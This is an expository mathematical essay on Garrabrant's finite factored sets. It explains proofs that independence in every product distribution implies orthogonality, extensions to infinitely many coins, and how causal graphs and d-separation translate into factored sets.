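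Q(x and z) Q(y and z) = Q(x and y and z) Q(z).

In particular, Q(z) divides the product on the left.

### Dividing the blocks between two histories

The number 6 divides 4 × 9 but divides neither 4 nor 9, because its prime divisor 2 divides only the 4 and its prime divisor 3 divides only the 9. A prime can't be split this way, so if it divides a product, it divides at least one of the numbers multiplied. Irreducible polynomials have the same property, because every polynomial with real coefficients is a product of irreducible ones in only one way, apart from order and constant multiples.

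Let K be any block of z. Its polynomial Q_K(z) divides Q(z), so it divides Q(x and z) Q(y and z) for all values x of X and y of Y. If Q_K(z) failed to divide Q(x and z) for some x and Q(y and z) for some y, it couldn't divide the product of those two polynomials. So Q_K(z) divides either Q(x and z) for every x or Q(y and z) for every y.

By the division test, K is then outside the history of X on z or outside the history of Y on z. Both histories are unions of blocks, and no block is in both, so the histories share no factor. This holds for every value z of Z, so X and Y are orthogonal given Z.

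Coins 1 and 3 share out the blocks as 4 and 9 share out the primes of 6. Let x be "coin 1 shows 0" and y "coin 3 shows 0". Then

Q(x and z) Q(y and z) = a₀c₀(d₀ + d₁) × (a₀c₀ + a₁c₁)d₀ = Q(z) × a₀c₀d₀.

Here d₀ + d₁ divides the polynomial for coin 1, and a₀c₀ + a₁c₁ divides the polynomial for coin 3. The quotient a₀c₀d₀ is the polynomial of 000, the only outcome in which x, y and z all hold. The other values of coins 1 and 3 give the same result with different subscripts, so these coins are orthogonal given that coins 1 and 2 match.

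For coins 1 and 2, let y be "coin 2 shows 0" instead. Both polynomials are now a₀c₀(d₀ + d₁), and a₀c₀ + a₁c₁ doesn't divide their product. The difference G is

−a₀a₁c₀c₁(d₀ + d₁)²,

which is negative whenever all the probabilities are positive. So coins 1 and 2 are dependent given that they match unless one of them is certain.

The division test also detects entanglement that doesn't show up under particular probabilities. Given that the first two coins match, if coin 3 is fair, coin 1 is independent of whether coins 1 and 3 match, just as the first of two coins is independent of a match if the second is fair. But a₀c₀ + a₁c₁ does not divide the polynomials of either variable, so both histories contain the block {1, 2}.

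Once Garrabrant has turned the independences into an equation between polynomials, his proof uses only the fact that Q(z) divides Q(x and z) Q(y and z). He therefore states separately that X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if this divisibility holds for all values x, y and z. The quotient is then always Q(x and y and z), so we don't have to check it.

### Changing one factor's probabilities at a time

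Garrabrant and colleagues give a second proof, which their co-author Matthias Mayer found and which they consider more elegant. It also describes histories in terms of probabilities. A factor is relevant to an event A given an event C if we can change P(A | C) by changing only that factor's probabilities, where C must have positive probability before and after the change. Mayer's proof shows that the history of A on C contains exactly the relevant factors. (The history of an event is the history of the question whether it occurs.)

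For the three coins, let C be the event that the first two match and A the event that the first shows 0. If the first coin is fair, P(A | C) equals the probability that the second coin shows 0. Changing that probability from 0.5 to 0.8 therefore changes P(A | C), so the second coin is relevant even though A depends only on the first. The first coin is relevant too. Changing the third coin's probabilities never changes P(A | C), so the relevant factors are {1, 2}, the same as the history in the table.

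Suppose now that A and B are independent given C in every product distribution. Mayer first shows that no factor is relevant to both. Let P and P′ be two product distributions that differ only in one factor's probabilities, and let M be their average. M is also a product distribution, because P and P′ agree on all the other factors. (With two factors this could fail: if we average "both coins certainly show 0" and "both certainly show 1", the coins always match and are no longer independent.) If we condition on nothing, the independence of A and B in P and P′ gives

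M(A and B) − M(A) M(B) = 1/4 × [P(A) − P′(A)] × [P(B) − P′(B)].

A and B are also independent in M, so the left side is 0. One of the two brackets is therefore 0, so the change from P to P′ affects the probability of at most one of the events. When we condition on C, a different positive number replaces 1/4, and the conclusion is the same.

This formula also shows how averaging can expose a dependence. For two coin tosses, let A be "the first coin shows 0" and B be "the coins match". The second coin shows 0 with probability 0.9 in both P and P′, while the first always shows 0 in P and always shows 1 in P′. A and B are independent in both distributions, because A is certain in P and impossible in P′. From P to P′, the probability of A falls from 1 to 0 and that of B falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so the right side of the formula is 1/4 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2. In the average of P and P′, the first coin is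 fair, and A and B happen together with probability 0.45. Independence would require 0.25, and the difference is 0.2, which matches the formula.

So far we have only shown that a single change can't affect both events. A factor might still affect A through one change and B through another. In this example, changing the first coin's probabilities affects A but not B if the second coin is fair, but affects both if the second coin is biased. If some change to a factor affects A, all sufficiently similar changes do too, because the probabilities vary continuously. So none of these changes affects B. As we move in a straight line from the original change to any other change to the same factor, the effect on B, after we clear the fractions, is a polynomial in the distance moved. This polynomial is 0 at infinitely many points near the start, so it is 0 everywhere. The factor is therefore irrelevant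 to B.

It remains to show that the history of A on C is the set of relevant factors. A history contains all of them, because the rectangle condition lets us cancel the probabilities of the factors outside the history from P(A | C). The harder part is to show that the relevant factors are enough to generate A on C:

1. Changing several irrelevant factors together leaves P(A | C) unchanged. We can change them one at a time, but we have to keep C possible. Suppose that C is a match between the first two coins and A is "coin 3 shows 0", so coins 1 and 2 are irrelevant. If both certainly show 0 and we want both to show 1, turning coin 1 first would make a match impossible. We can instead make both coins fair, one after the other, and then do the same starting from the distribution in which both show 1. P(A | C) stays the same along both routes, and they end at the same distribution.
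2. In particular, we can make the irrelevant factors certain to have any values that are possible given C. This has the same effect on the probability of A given C as learning those values. A is therefore independent of the irrelevant factors given C.
3. Let B be the event that the irrelevant factors have some particular values. By step 2, A and B are independent given C in every product distribution, so a factor that is relevant to A is irrelevant to B. Applying step 2 to B shows that B is independent of the factors relevant to A. The relevant and irrelevant factors are therefore independent of each other given C, which means that the relevant ones satisfy the rectangle condition on C.
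4. Take any outcome in C and replace the values of its irrelevant factors with those of another outcome in C. By step 3, the result is in C. Compare the distribution that makes the original outcome certain with the one that makes the new outcome certain. They differ only in irrelevant factors, so A has the same probability given C in both. A therefore occurs in both outcomes or in neither.

By steps 3 and 4, the factors relevant to A generate A on C, so they include A's whole history. Since no factor is relevant to both A and B, their histories don't overlap. This proves the converse for events. It extends to variables because the history of a variable is the union of the histories of its values.

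### Independence in a small region

We have seen that if X and Y are independent given Z in all product distributions within some positive distance of a given one, they are independent given Z in every product distribution, and therefore orthogonal given Z. A set of product distributions is open if, for each distribution in it, it also contains all product distributions within some positive distance of that one. So X and Y are orthogonal given Z if they are independent given Z throughout some non-empty open set of product distributions. Garrabrant and colleagues call this result strong completeness.

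For three coins, the distributions in which every coin shows heads with a probability strictly between 0.49 and 0.51 form an open set. If two variables are independent in all of these, they are orthogonal. The distributions in which coin 3 is exactly fair do not form an open set, because even a tiny bias in coin 3 gives a distribution outside the set. In all of these infinitely many distributions, coin 1 is independent of whether coins 1 and 3 match, given that coins 1 and 2 match, even though these variables are entangled.

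Strong completeness also follows from the polynomial proof. When we divide each factor's numbers by their sum, some positive inputs become distributions in the open set. All such inputs together form an open set, and G is 0 on all of it, so G must be the zero polynomial.

### Infinitely many coins

The polynomial proof needs finitely many outcomes, since otherwise the polynomials would have infinitely many terms. With infinitely many factors, each term would also be an infinite product, and some variables would have no history. Garrabrant gives two examples in which the factors are an infinite sequence of coins.

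One is the variable "are there finitely many heads?", which has no smallest generating set. So we can't define orthogonality in the usual way. Garrabrant's first alternative is to call two variables orthogonal if they have generating sets that share no coin. Every generating set of this variable leaves out only finitely many coins, so any two of them overlap, and the variable is not orthogonal to itself. But by Kolmogorov's zero-one law, the answer is yes with probability 0 or 1 in every product distribution. The variable is therefore independent of itself in all of them, so independence in every product distribution doesn't imply orthogonality under this definition.

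Another option is to define the history as the intersection of all the generating sets, even if the intersection doesn't generate the variable. This variable then has an empty history and is orthogonal to itself, although it has two values. Garrabrant finds this unintuitive but thinks it may be right, because it fits the zero-one law.

His other example is a problem for both definitions. Let X be "are all the coins heads?" and Y be "are all the coins tails?" If every coin shows heads, turning over any one of them changes the answer to X, so the only set that generates X is the set of all the coins. The same is true of Y, so the two variables depend on exactly the same coins and ought to be entangled.

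But the two events are independent in every product distribution. The probability that all the coins show heads is the product of their probabilities of heads. If this infinite product is positive, those probabilities approach 1. The probabilities of tails then approach 0, so the probability that all the coins show tails is 0. At least one of the two events therefore has probability 0, and an event with probability 0 is independent of every event.

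This can't happen with finitely many coins. Ten fair coins all land heads with probability 1/1,024 and all land tails with the same probability. If these events were independent, they would happen together with probability 1/1,048,576, but they can't happen together. Adding coins makes the required probability smaller, but it stays above 0 for any finite number of coins.

Because of this example, Garrabrant doesn't expect the fundamental theorem to hold for arbitrary factored sets. He conjectured in 2021 that it holds when there are finitely many factors, even if some have infinitely many parts. Histories still exist in that case, but the polynomial proof doesn't apply directly.

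### Ignoring events of probability zero

In a 2024 paper, revised in April 2025, Mayer proves a theorem for any number of factors by ignoring events that have probability 0 under a reference distribution. The histories of X and Y are disjoint, apart from exceptions with probability 0, if and only if X and Y are independent given Z in every product distribution that also gives the ignored events probability 0. If the reference distribution describes infinitely many fair coins, "all heads" and "all tails" both have probability 0. The theory treats both variables as constants with empty histories, so they are orthogonal, which agrees with their independence. Suppose instead that the first coin shows tails with probability 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. Then "all heads" has probability of about 0.29, and its history contains every coin. But "all tails" has probability 0 and an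 empty history, so the two are still orthogonal.

Mayer extends the argument about relevant factors because his proof can't use polynomials. Intersecting the sets one by one might never end, so he uses Zorn's lemma, a standard tool for finding minimal elements in infinite collections, to show that a smallest generating set exists.

For an infinite sequence of coin flips, a theorem with fair coins as the reference distribution doesn't cover coins that all show heads with probability 0.51. With probability 1, the share of heads tends to 0.51 for these coins and to 0.5 for fair coins, so each distribution gives probability 0 to a set of sequences that has probability 1 under the other. The theorem covers only coins whose biases shrink fast enough along the sequence. Mayer mentions removing the reference distribution as possible future work.

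If there are finitely many factors and each has countably many parts, the reference distribution can give every outcome a positive probability, as it can with finitely many outcomes. The restriction then excludes nothing, so Mayer's theorem implies Garrabrant's conjecture in this case. If a factor has uncountably many parts, such as one for each real number, no distribution can give all of them positive probability.

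## A causal graph rewritten as a factored set

We can't turn a causal graph into a factored set by using its nodes as factors, because factors are independent in a product distribution and nodes with an arrow between them usually aren't. As Garrabrant explained to Filan, if Y depends partly on X, one factor should stand for whatever goes into X, and another for the extra randomness that goes into Y once we know X. Garrabrant and colleagues turned this into a construction for any finite graph whose nodes have finitely many values.

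### A chain with five factors

In the chain A → B → C, where each node is 0 or 1, A could be whether it rains, B whether the pavement is wet, and C whether someone slips. The construction has one factor for each node and each setting of its parents. A has no parents, so it has a single factor, also called A. B has two factors. B₀ is the value B takes if A = 0 (whether the pavement would be wet if it didn't rain), and B₁ is the value it takes if A = 1 (whether the pavement would be wet if it rained). Likewise, C takes the value C₀ if B = 0 and C₁ if B = 1.

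Five binary factors give 32 outcomes. In the outcome with A = 1, B₀ = 0, B₁ = 1, C₀ = 0 and C₁ = 0, it rains, the pavement gets wet and nobody slips. B₀ and C₀ have no effect here because it rained and the pavement is wet. Every outcome has two unused factors like these, so each of the eight combinations of A, B and C comes from four outcomes.

The probability that B₁ = 1 is the graph's P(B = 1 | A = 1). If it rains with probability 0.3, and the pavement is wet with probability 0.9 when it rains and 0.1 when it doesn't, then P(B = 1) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. The chain has five free probabilities, one for A, two for B and two for C, and the same five determine a product distribution on the five factors.

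Different product distributions can give the same distribution of A, B and C. If the probability of rain is 0, for example, B₁ never matters, so changing its probability changes the product distribution but not the distribution of A, B and C. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore aren't quite right to state that the product distributions match the distributions obeying the graph's formula one to one. Their results don't depend on this, because they only need every product distribution to give a distribution that obeys the formula, and every distribution that obeys it to arise in this way, both of which are true.

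### Histories in the chain

Without conditioning, the history of B is {A, B₀, B₁}, because B copies B₀ or B₁ depending on A, like the selector. The history of C contains all five factors. Even A can change C, if B₀ differs from B₁ and C₀ differs from C₁. Conditioning on each node in turn gives:

| Node | Nothing known | A = 0 | B = 0 | C = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | none | A, B₀, B₁ | all five |
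| B | A, B₀, B₁ | B₀ | none | all five |
| C | all five | B₀, C₀, C₁ | C₀ | none |

If we learn that a node is 1 instead of 0, B₁ replaces B₀ in the column for A, C₁ replaces C₀ in the column for B, and nothing else changes.

When B = 0, the factors A, B₀ and B₁ have only four possible combinations: 000, 001, 100 and 110. A takes two values, and B₀ and B₁ together take three, so {A} fails the counting test for the rectangle condition because 2 × 3 is 6, not 4. {B₀} and {B₁} fail with the same numbers. The three factors therefore form one block, and the history of A contains all three. C₀ and C₁ remain free, and C equals C₀, so its history is {C₀}. The two histories share no factor. The same is true when B = 1, so A and C are orthogonal given B.

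This is the only orthogonality in the table, apart from cases where we condition on one of the two nodes we are comparing. For example, changing the probabilities of any one factor can change both P(A = 0 | C = 0) and P(B = 0 | C = 0), so the histories of A and B given C = 0 both contain every factor.

### A common effect

For the graph A → C ← B with binary variables, A and B get one factor each, and C gets one for each of the four combinations of A and B. These six binary factors give 64 outcomes. A and B are orthogonal because the history of each contains only its own factor. Conditional on C, both histories contain all six factors, so A and B are no longer orthogonal, which agrees with d-separation.

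In the earlier example, the pavement was wet exactly when it rained or a pipe broke. This rule corresponds to a product distribution in which the factor for "no rain, no broken pipe" is certainly 0 and the other three factors of C are certainly 1.

A node with k binary parents needs 2^k factors, one for each row of its conditional probability table. The construction therefore adds no probabilities to estimate, but it does add outcomes. A binary node with five binary parents has 32 factors, which multiply the number of outcomes by more than four billion.

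### d-separation and ancestry

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one set of nodes d-separates two others in the graph if and only if the corresponding variables are orthogonal given it in the factored set. Their proof has three steps:

1. The classic theorem about d-separation turns it into conditional independence in every distribution that obeys the graph's formula.
2. By the correspondence between distributions, this is the same as conditional independence in every product distribution.
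3. The fundamental theorem turns this into orthogonality.

Garrabrant and colleagues also say that the classic theorem follows from the fundamental theorem. But deriving it from the result above would be circular, because the first step of that result's proof uses the classic theorem. We would need a direct proof that d-separation matches orthogonality, which they say is possible but don't give.

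The four semigraphoid axioms give a short proof that d-separation implies orthogonality. Once we know the values of a node's parents, the node equals one of its own factors. Its parents and other non-descendants depend only on the factors of other nodes, so the node is orthogonal to its non-descendants given its parents. Every d-separation follows from statements of this kind by the semigraphoid axioms, and orthogonality obeys those axioms. To prove the converse, we would have to show that an active path always gives the variables at its ends a common factor.

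Order in time also carries over. The history of a node contains its own factors and those of all its ancestors, so a node X is an ancestor of a node Y exactly when X is strictly before Y. In the chain, A is strictly before B, and B is strictly before C.

The common cause A ← B → C also gives five binary factors and 32 outcomes, but in this graph B is strictly before both A and C. Since data on these three nodes can't distinguish the common cause from the chain, the translation has to take its order from the arrows drawn in the graph.

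Mayer points out that d-separation and ancestry together determine the graph. The d-separations show which nodes have an arrow between them and the direction of some arrows, and ancestry supplies the other directions. If the history of X lies inside that of Y, X is the ancestor (Mayer's sentence about histories names the wrong node). So if we translate a graph and remember which variables were its nodes, we can recover every arrow.

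### Independences that graphs miss

The earlier example has two bits, their average Y, and Z, which is Y plus a noise bit. The pair of bits is orthogonal to Z given Y, and Y is orthogonal to Z given the pair. If the intersection axiom held, Z would be orthogonal to the pair and Y together. But it isn't, because Z can be 2 only if Y is 1.

d-separation satisfies the axiom, so no graph on these variables can match the orthogonalities. This holds whether the two bits share a node, as before, or have separate nodes. The same argument applies to the average of any number of variables.

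The natural graph has arrows from the two bits to Y and from Y to Z. Y has three possible values and Z has five, so translating this graph gives:

- two factors with two parts each, for the bits;
- four factors with three parts each, for Y;
- three factors with five parts each, for Z.

This gives nine factors and 2² × 3⁴ × 5³ = 40,500 outcomes, compared with eight when we start from the three bits. In the larger set, the bits no longer determine Y. If both bits are 0, Y still depends on its factor for that case, and so does Z. Y and Z are therefore entangled given the bits. Some product distributions make Y the average of the bits, but only by making all four of Y's factors deterministic. Y and Z are then independent given the bits, but the graph's structure does not imply this independence.

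The selector gives a similar result. In its natural graph, W and W′ each have the parents S, C₁ and C₂, so each needs eight factors. The three coins add one factor each, so the translation has 19 factors and 524,288 outcomes. W and W′ are entangled given S in this set, although they are orthogonal given S in the original set of eight outcomes.

Translating a graph into a factored set therefore never adds a new orthogonality between the graph's nodes. Factored sets can represent more than graphs can because some factored sets don't come from graphs. Garrabrant and colleagues express this using perfect maps. A perfect map of a distribution is a model whose structure implies exactly the independences that the distribution has. If a graph is a perfect map of a distribution, so is the factored set translated from it, but some distributions have a perfect map that is a factored set and none that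 is a graph.

### Does D-separation help?

D-separation is a 1990 rule by Geiger, Verma and Pearl for graphs with marked deterministic nodes. Under this rule, a marked node can also block a path if the nodes we condition on determine it. Garrabrant and colleagues add that even this rule doesn't cover the example of the average.

In the natural graph, we would mark Y as a function of the two bits. Ordinary d-separation shows that the bits are independent of Z given Y. To show that Y is independent of Z given the bits, D-separation would have to block the arrow from Y to Z. Y is at the end of this path, so this works only if a determined node can block a path that starts from it. Under Geiger and Pearl's similar rule from 1988 it can, as with the die's parity and the lamp. If D-separation treats the ends of a path in the same way, it shows both independences, and the remark is wrong about this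 example.

Mayer accepts that D-separation captures the independences of graphs with marked nodes. He instead criticizes it for leaving their functions "in general position", so it finds only independences that hold whatever the functions are.

Suppose someone overhears the cipher's message M imperfectly and writes down L. The graph has arrows from M and the key K to the ciphertext C, which we mark as a function of both, and an arrow from M to L. The ciphertext and the key together determine the message, so M is independent of L given C and K. If C were instead 1 only when M and K are both 1, a key of 0 would make the ciphertext 0 whatever the message is, so M and L would remain dependent given C and K. Both cases have the same graph with the same mark, so D-separation must give the same answer for both. Under D-separation the path from M to L is active, which is the wrong answer for the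 cipher.

D-separation misses the selector's orthogonality for the same reason. The marks show that W and W′ are functions of the three coins, but not that they always copy different coins.

### Are factored sets graphs in disguise?

In the discussion after Garrabrant's 2021 talk, one reader suggested that a factored set is close to a structural causal model, in which each node is a function of its parents and its own independent source of noise. In the chain A → B → C, C is a function of B and some noise, and B is a function of A and some other noise. If we substitute the formula for B into the formula for C, and do the same throughout the graph, every node becomes a function of noise sources alone. We can then draw a graph whose only roots are the noise sources, with arrows from them to everything we observe, and on this view those roots are the factors.

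Garrabrant and colleagues make the same comparison. The usual form has one noise source for each node, so in the chain (B₀, B₁) and (C₀, C₁) would each be a single factor with four values. This gives the same 32 outcomes with three factors instead of five, and A and C are still orthogonal given B.

The difference is that B₀ and B₁ no longer have to be independent. Perhaps some pavements are sheltered and stay dry in any weather. We can't check whether B₀ and B₁ are independent by observing A, B and C, because each observation reveals only one of B₀ and B₁. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their independent factors fit the principle of independent mechanisms, which holds that the processes producing different variables are independent. But B₀ and B₁ both belong to the process that produces B, so the principle doesn't require them to be independent.

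The objection is right that both kinds of model consist of independent noise and functions of it. But the arrows in such a graph aren't enough to determine conditional orthogonality. In the graph for the chain, the factor A has arrows to both the observed A and C, and conditioning on B doesn't block this path, so d-separation fails to show that A and C are orthogonal given B. A better rule for reading the arrows wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose we replace C with D, which records whether the number of factors equal to 1 is odd. D has the same arrows as C because both depend on all five factors. But D still depends on A, B₀ and B₁ after we learn B, so it isn't orthogonal to A given B. We need the functions themselves to tell C and D apart, and histories on events depend on those functions.

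Garrabrant replied that the picture of noise sources and arrows is natural only for someone who starts from Pearl's theory. He told Filan his own approach is to "throw all the graphs away". An arrow means that one variable "listens to" another. He thinks it makes no sense to ask whether Y listens to X or X′ if the two always have the same value.

The same difficulty arises when one variable is a coarse version of another. A model of an agent might have one node for the agent and another for a simplified description of it, and we would have to decide which node should point to the agent's action. Garrabrant said that if he had to use a graph, he would at least join the two nodes with an undirected line, to show a logical connection rather than a causal one.

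This reply gives a reason not to treat the arrows between observed variables as basic when some variables are functions of others. The reason is much weaker for a fixed list of noisy variables, none of which is a function of the others, and an ordinary graph is enough in that case. The reply doesn't show that graphs can't express the theory, since someone could always draw the noise sources and write the functions beside them.

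### What disappears with the arrows

Arrows also show what happens when someone changes a variable by hand. If someone wets the pavement with a hose, B becomes 1 but the weather stays the same. We represent this in the graph by removing the arrow from A to B and setting B to 1. In the translated chain, conditioning on the event that B₀ and B₁ are both 1 gives the same result. This event doesn't link A to any other factor, so the probability of rain stays at 0.3. Learning only that the pavement is wet raises it to 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79.

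But we need to know to change B₀ and B₁, because setting A and B₁ to 1 also makes the pavement wet, by making it rain. If we keep the list of nodes, we can find B's factors, because they are in B's history but not in A's. Other variables have no factors of their own. To make two coins match, for example, we could turn over either one, and the factored set doesn't determine which.

A factored set also has no notion of direct cause. If we add an arrow from A to C in the chain, C needs four factors, so there are seven factors and 128 outcomes. A is still strictly before B, and B strictly before C. The only change in the relations among the three nodes is that A and C are now entangled given B.

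Even the direct arrow from A to B has no counterpart in the order. The joint variable of A and B₀ has the history {A, B₀}, so it is strictly after A and strictly before B. In a graph, "direct" means that no other listed node comes between the two. A factored set includes every variable we can define on its outcomes, so it has no such list unless we choose one.

The graph is also much shorter to write down. A chain of 30 binary nodes has 29 arrows, while its translation has 59 factors and more than 500 quadrillion outcomes. Replacing the list of outcomes with the factors and a short rule for each node would still require writing down the graph, because each rule has to specify the node's parents, whose values determine which of the node's factors to use.
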